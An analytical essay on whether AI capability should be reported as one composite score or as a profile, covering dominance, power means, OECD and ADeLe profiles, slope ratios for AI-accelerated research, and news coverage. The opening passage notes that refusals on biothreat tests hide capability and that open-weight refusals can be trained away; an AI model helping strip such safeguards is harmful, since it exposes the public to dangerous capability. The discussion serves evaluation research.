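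Many safety benchmarks also measure whether a model refuses a harmful request, not whether it could fulfil one. Refusals can make a model look less capable than it is. On OpenAI's test of practical know-how about biological threats, Astra got 63% of the answers right, below the expert baseline of 80%. But it refused or only partly answered many questions. When OpenAI counts those as correct to get an upper limit, the score rises to 90%, which is above the baseline.

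Refusing counts as a success on a safety benchmark, but on a test of dangerous capability it hides what the model would do if someone got around its safeguards. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, would score differently on harmful requests even though they are the same underlying model. Adding safety and capability results into one score would let good behaviour cancel out dangerous ability. That may be acceptable for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, but it is much less acceptable for an open-weight model, because users can train the refusals away.

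### Rapid growth as a warning sign

A general index looks like a natural measure for one danger. If AI systems begin to speed up AI research, models may improve faster than developers can test and secure them. The concern is then the overall pace of progress rather than the level of any one skill.

OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement includes a trigger of this kind. A model reaches the threshold if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it causes an improvement as large as the one from o1 to o3, two of OpenAI's reasoning models, in one fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI calls this second condition a lagging indicator, and it is met only after the faster pace has lasted several months. The framework doesn't specify how to measure whether two improvements are equally large.

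Anthropic has used a general index for this purpose. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, examines progress on the company's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of notes on that card, explains the method. Anthropic splits the trend at an earlier model, fits a straight line to each part and divides the later slope by the earlier one:

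slope ratio = points per year after the split / points per year before it

A ratio of 2 means progress has become twice as fast. For Mythos Preview, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where Anthropic split the trend, according to an overview of the card on the same site. The choice of split would therefore determine whether a rule that reacts to a twofold acceleration is triggered.

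A rough calculation shows why the split matters so much. A comment on *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's figures. The earlier trend was about 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. If the model at the split was exactly on the trend and came out t years earlier, the ratio between the two end points is

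1 + 5.8 / (13.6 × t)

This gives 3.6 if the split is two months earlier, 1.9 if it is six months earlier and 1.4 if it is a year earlier. The same lead counts as more than a doubling only if the later period is shorter than about five months. Anthropic's fitted lines also use the models in between, but they have the same problem.

Requiring the acceleration to be sustained would help, because a single strong model couldn't then determine the result. The evidence since Mythos Preview is hard to interpret, though. According to the comment, Mythos Preview probably hadn't sped up research much, because the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was only one point above the old trend. But Opus 4.7 scored below Mythos Preview, so it didn't advance the frontier, and its score is weak evidence of the frontier's pace.

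The newest models also have the least certain scores. Most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's index were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its position less certain, and that position largely determines the later slope. The slope also depends on how the scale is spaced, because stretching the upper part of an index like the ECI would make steady progress look like an acceleration.

Even a reliable slope ratio would measure only the acceleration, not its cause. Anthropic's threshold for AI research concerns a dramatic acceleration attributable to AI, and the company traced the bend at Mythos Preview to advances by human researchers. It therefore concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, although with less confidence than for any earlier model.

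Outsiders can't easily check that judgement. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview also reports that the model made staff about four times as productive. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, one straightforward reading of this claim is that the company would value the model's help as much as having its technical employees do four hours of work in every hour without it. Redwood Research writes that a gain of that size would radically shorten its timelines for AI progress, and calls for better estimates. Even if staff were four times as productive, models might not improve four times as fast, because progress also depends on computing power and how long experiments take.

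## Reporting a profile alongside or instead of one number

Measures of generality and of danger need different formulas, but some comparisons give the same result under nearly all of them. In the results of Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 matches or beats GPT-4 in every area. It therefore ranks at least as high as GPT-4 under any rule that never lowers the overall score when the score in one area rises. Such rules include caps, minimums, pass rules and averages with any weights.

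The size of the gap between the two models depends on the rule used to combine their scores. It is 30 points on the plain average (57% versus 27%), 17 points on Fourati's coherence score (24% versus 7%) and zero on the minimum, because both models score zero on memory storage.

### Dominance

GPT-5 dominates GPT-4 because it scores at least as high in every area and higher in at least one. This comparison needs no weights or common scale because it only compares scores within the same area, but it leaves many pairs unranked, including Even and Uneven. If scores in different areas are unrelated, the chance that one of two systems dominates the other is 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ for n areas, which is one in eight for four areas and one in 512 for ten. The chance is higher when scores in different areas are positively correlated. The table assumes that scores follow a joint normal distribution with the same correlation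 between every pair of areas.

| Correlation between areas | Four areas | Ten areas |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 18% |
| 0.8 | 63% | 46% |

Among the seven models listed earlier from Hobbhahn and colleagues' proposal for the European Commission, one model dominates the other in 15 of the 21 pairs. This is mostly because o3-mini beats the rest on all four benchmarks and DeepSeek-R1 loses to the rest on all four. Dominance tends to settle only the easy cases, and the six pairs it leaves unranked include GPT-4o and Mistral Large, whose order could decide whether Mistral has extra legal duties.

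A small change in scores can also end dominance. GPT-4 and GPT-5 tie on speed, so if a grader had given GPT-4 one more point there, GPT-5 would no longer dominate it, even though GPT-4's total would have risen only from 27% to 28%. Dividing an area into finer parts can have the same effect, since the weaker system then needs to score higher on only one of them.

### Profiles from expert judgement

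When two systems are left unranked, a published profile at least lets readers see where each is ahead. The OECD's AI Capability Indicators (2025) rate AI in nine areas and give no total. Each scale runs from 1, for problems that researchers solved long ago, to 5, for systems that can do everything people can do in that area. The ratings describe the best systems of November 2024. The project took five years, and the OECD credits 32 experts with writing the technical report and another 25 with reviewing it.

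| Area | Level | Systems that the OECD discusses |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | large language models such as GPT-4o |
| Social interaction | 2 | language models, Sony's robot dog AIBO |
| Problem solving | 2 | planning software, language models |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, which plays board games |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | language models |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | language models |
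| Vision | 3 | advanced vision systems |
| Manipulation | 2 | factory robot arms |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | delivery robots, industrial automation |

These nine ratings describe a whole field, and no single system has all of them. In creativity, for example, the OECD considers language models typical level 2 systems. The ratings average 2.4, but that average wouldn't describe any available system. It would also treat the step from 2 to 3 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, although the levels aren't defined as equally spaced. The OECD put the steps already achieved at the lower levels and the remaining ones at the upper levels, so it is unsurprising that every rating is a 2 or a 3.

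Even a profile without a total contains aggregation rules. To reach a level, a system must reliably have "most aspects" of the ability described at that level, which is a k-of-n rule without a stated k. Language models only just reach level 3 in language. A stricter panel would have given them a 2 because the models hallucinate, reason poorly and can't learn as they go, but the experts decided that they met most of the other requirements.

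### Profiles from test results

The ADeLe Team objects that the OECD's levels come from experts rather than experiments, though it accepts that the simpler approach can help policymakers. Its own profiles of 18 abilities come from test results. For each ability, a chart shows how a model's success rate falls as questions demand more of that ability.

The same 18 scales also describe tasks, so a user can compare what a job requires with what a model can do. Suppose a job requires level 4 in quantitative reasoning and level 2 in scientific knowledge. Model J has levels of 5 and 3, and model K has 3.5 and 5. K has the higher average, 4.25 to 4, but J is the better choice because K's reasoning is below the required level. The user can see this from the job's requirements without deciding how much reasoning is worth compared with knowledge in general. The ADeLe Team reports that the initial choice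 of abilities matters little, as long as researchers then check which ones predict a model's results.

Google DeepMind's framework of ten mental faculties would also produce a profile. For each faculty, Burnell and colleagues would report the percentage of their human sample that a system outperforms. The people and the system would do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Eight of the faculties are building blocks, such as perception, memory and attention. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require a system to combine several of these building blocks.

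A percentile is easy to understand, but it saturates. If human scores follow a normal distribution, going from the median to the 84th percentile takes as large an improvement as going from the 98th to the 99.9th. Above the best person in the sample, further progress doesn't change the percentile. A profile also requires combining task scores within each faculty, for which Burnell and colleagues suggest a simple aggregate or item response theory. This is the same problem of combining scores on a smaller scale, though the tasks within a faculty at least resemble one another.

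The profiles in their paper describe three invented systems. The researchers found large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and Burnell and colleagues announced that Google had launched a competition to fill such gaps.

Gaps of this kind are easy to see in a profile. AGI Society's comparison of GPT-6 Astra with proposed tests of general intelligence lists the tests side by side and gives no total. For the Turing test, the results column has only "Prior GPT evidence". Anyone calculating a composite would have had to leave that test out or guess a score, and readers might not have known.

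### One number for capability and one for generality

A profile of 18 abilities is a lot to remember, and two numbers may be enough for some purposes. José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed such a pair in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021). They start from a system's success rate s(h) on tasks of difficulty h and calculate

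capability = ∫ s(h) dh

spread² = 2 ∫ h · s(h) dh − capability²

generality = 1 / spread

Suppose one system solves every task up to a difficulty of 5 and none above it, while another solves half of the tasks at every difficulty up to 10. Both have a capability of 5. The spread is 0 for the first system and 5 for the second, which fails many easy tasks and solves many hard ones. The system with the smaller spread is more general because its success depends only on a task's difficulty, not its kind. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measures to people, other animals and AI systems, and found that very specialised individuals can still have a high capability.

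The method needs a measure of difficulty that works across all kinds of tasks, and a different measure could change both numbers. A builder who has only area scores could instead report the mean and standard deviation of those scores. The model Even has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 0, while Uneven has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 42, so reporting both numbers distinguishes two models with the same average.

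With this simpler pair, GPT-5 looks less even than GPT-4, although it scores at least as high in every area. The standard deviation of the area scores is 31 points for GPT-5 and 27 for GPT-4. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean reverses the order, giving 55% for GPT-5 and 99% for GPT-4. A measure of generality therefore depends on the choice of formula too. It also doesn't identify the weak area, which a user choosing a system for a particular job usually needs to know.

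### A curve or a range

Another option is to report the composite score under many averaging rules. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati recommends looking at the whole curve of power means over the exponent p as well as its average. A high, flat curve means the system has similarly high scores across all capabilities, while a steep drop towards low exponents points to a serious weakness.

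Readers can also use the curves to see how a ranking depends on the exponent. A model that scores 50 in all four areas trails Uneven by 50 to 60 at p = 1 but leads it by 50 to 43 at p = 0.5. The curves cross at about p = 0.65, where the elasticity of substitution is nearly 3. Someone who thinks strengths can make up for weaknesses more easily than that should prefer Uneven. If one model's curve is higher at every exponent, the choice of exponent doesn't affect the ranking.

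But every curve still depends on the weights, and with equal weights it doesn't reflect which score belongs to which area. A model with 100 in hacking and 0 in memory has the same curve as one with those two scores swapped.

A composite with a range is more familiar. GPT-5's AGI score could appear as 57%, with a range from 44% to 61% for the alternative weights considered earlier. Unlike the 90% intervals of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which describe uncertainty in the estimate, this range describes disagreement about what the number should mean, so more testing would not narrow it. If both were combined into one interval, readers could not tell whether to ask for more tests or for better reasons for the weights.

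Ranges can also make a clear ranking look doubtful. A model that scored ten points higher than GPT-5 in speed and the same in everything else would have a range from 45% to 62% under the same weights. That overlaps almost completely with GPT-5's range, yet the model would score higher than GPT-5 under any positive weights. A range for the difference between two systems' scores avoids this problem, because it applies the same weights to both.

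### The case for publishing one number

Defenders of a single number can argue that many decisions are yes or no, such as whether to buy, release or regulate a system, and that anyone who bases such a decision on a profile is applying an aggregation rule, even if they never write it down. They can add that people can criticise a rule only if it is explicit.

The first step is fairly sound. Some decisions come in degrees, such as how many safeguards a model needs, but whether to add each safeguard is still a yes-or-no decision.

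The second step is close to a mathematical fact. A consistent official divides all possible profiles into those that pass and those that don't. If scores are whole numbers and a better score never turns a pass into a fail, the official's rule can always be written as one or more lists of minimums, where a system passes if it meets every minimum on at least one list. A hospital might accept an assistant with at least 80 in knowledge and 60 in memory, or one with at least 60 in knowledge and 90 in memory. If officials also consider matters outside the profile, such as the price or who will use the system, these become further inputs to the rule.

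The one exception is that a formula also covers profiles nobody has thought about, while a committee that judges systems one at a time commits itself only on those it has seen. This can go wrong, as with the procedure that would have exempted DeepSeek-R1 because of a token limit.

The Human Development Index is good evidence for the third step. Because its formula was public, Ravallion could work out how much income the index treated as equal to a year of life. Nobody can do that calculation for the seven criteria in Annex XIII of the EU AI Act, because they have no weights.

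The argument strongly supports explicit rules, but not using the same rule everywhere. A buyer who needs at least 50 in three of four areas should choose Even, and one who needs 90 or more in at least one area should choose Uneven. No single score can serve both buyers, whatever thresholds they set on it, because the first needs Even to score higher and the second needs Uneven to. Each decision therefore needs its own rule, which anyone can apply if the profile is public.

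The best argument for keeping a single number is that it lets people compare forecasts. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) argues that people who forecast AGI often mean different things by it, so they need a common definition before they can disagree properly. Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the AGI score paper, then makes a forecast that others can check, giving a 50% chance that a company will publicly release a model with an AGI score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

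A plain sum can rule out a large weakness in any area when the total is near the maximum. If ten areas are each scored in whole points out of ten, a total above 95% means at least 96 points. The model has then lost at most four points overall, so it must have earned at least six in every area.

Khoja and Hiscott nevertheless base their forecast on the profile. Of the seven areas where the models lose many points, they expect ordinary research and engineering to be enough in six. They think only long-term memory storage needs a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models. A critic of their dates would have to start with that judgement about memory, since the forecast isn't based on the combined score of 57.

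A drawback of using a separate rule for every decision is that, if there are twenty respectable formulas, a developer can advertise the one that makes its model look best. A fixed public score prevents that, and so does a rule that the buyer or regulator publishes before seeing any results.

### What happens to the profile in the news

Hendrycks and colleagues' website shows both the profile and the total, but much of the coverage led with the total. An episode of the podcast AI Daily Brief was titled *GPT-5 is 58% AGI* (2025), using the total from the earlier version of the paper. The line under the headline of Khoja and Hiscott's article includes the words "we're already halfway to AGI", although the article discusses the areas one by one.

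Some coverage kept part of the profile. Red Hot Cyber's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025) gave the two totals and added that the models' abilities were uneven. Everyday AI Made Simple, another podcast, presented the 58% as a major leap forward, then named memory and dependability as the biggest remaining barriers.

Critics of the average also put a single number in a title. A forum post about Fourati's alternative, *Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, gave GPT-5's score in its title as about 24%. Both figures come from the same ten results, but someone who read only the two titles would learn only that people disagree about GPT-5.

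Specialists also simplify. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) explains that Google DeepMind's levels separate depth from breadth, but then reports that Morris and colleagues placed current systems at Competent narrow AI and at no level of AGI, when they had rated ChatGPT as Emerging AGI. The ADeLe Team makes a related complaint about METR's time horizon. It calls the time horizon arguably the most influential idea in AI evaluation in 2025, mostly because a single measure of task length is so easy to understand.

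Journalists can include a second figure when it is short and obviously relevant. After Astra's release, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported both the model's "headline score" of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and its 62.7% with the standard software. Two results from one benchmark are much easier to report than results for ten areas.

These examples are too few to show what readers remember. Researchers could test this by giving some people the total, others the profile and others both, then asking each group to choose a model for a job that depends on memory. If people with both did no better than people with only the total, publishing the profile next to the number would not be enough. Until someone runs this experiment, an easy precaution is to put the weakest area in the headline, as in "57%, with zero for long-term memory storage".
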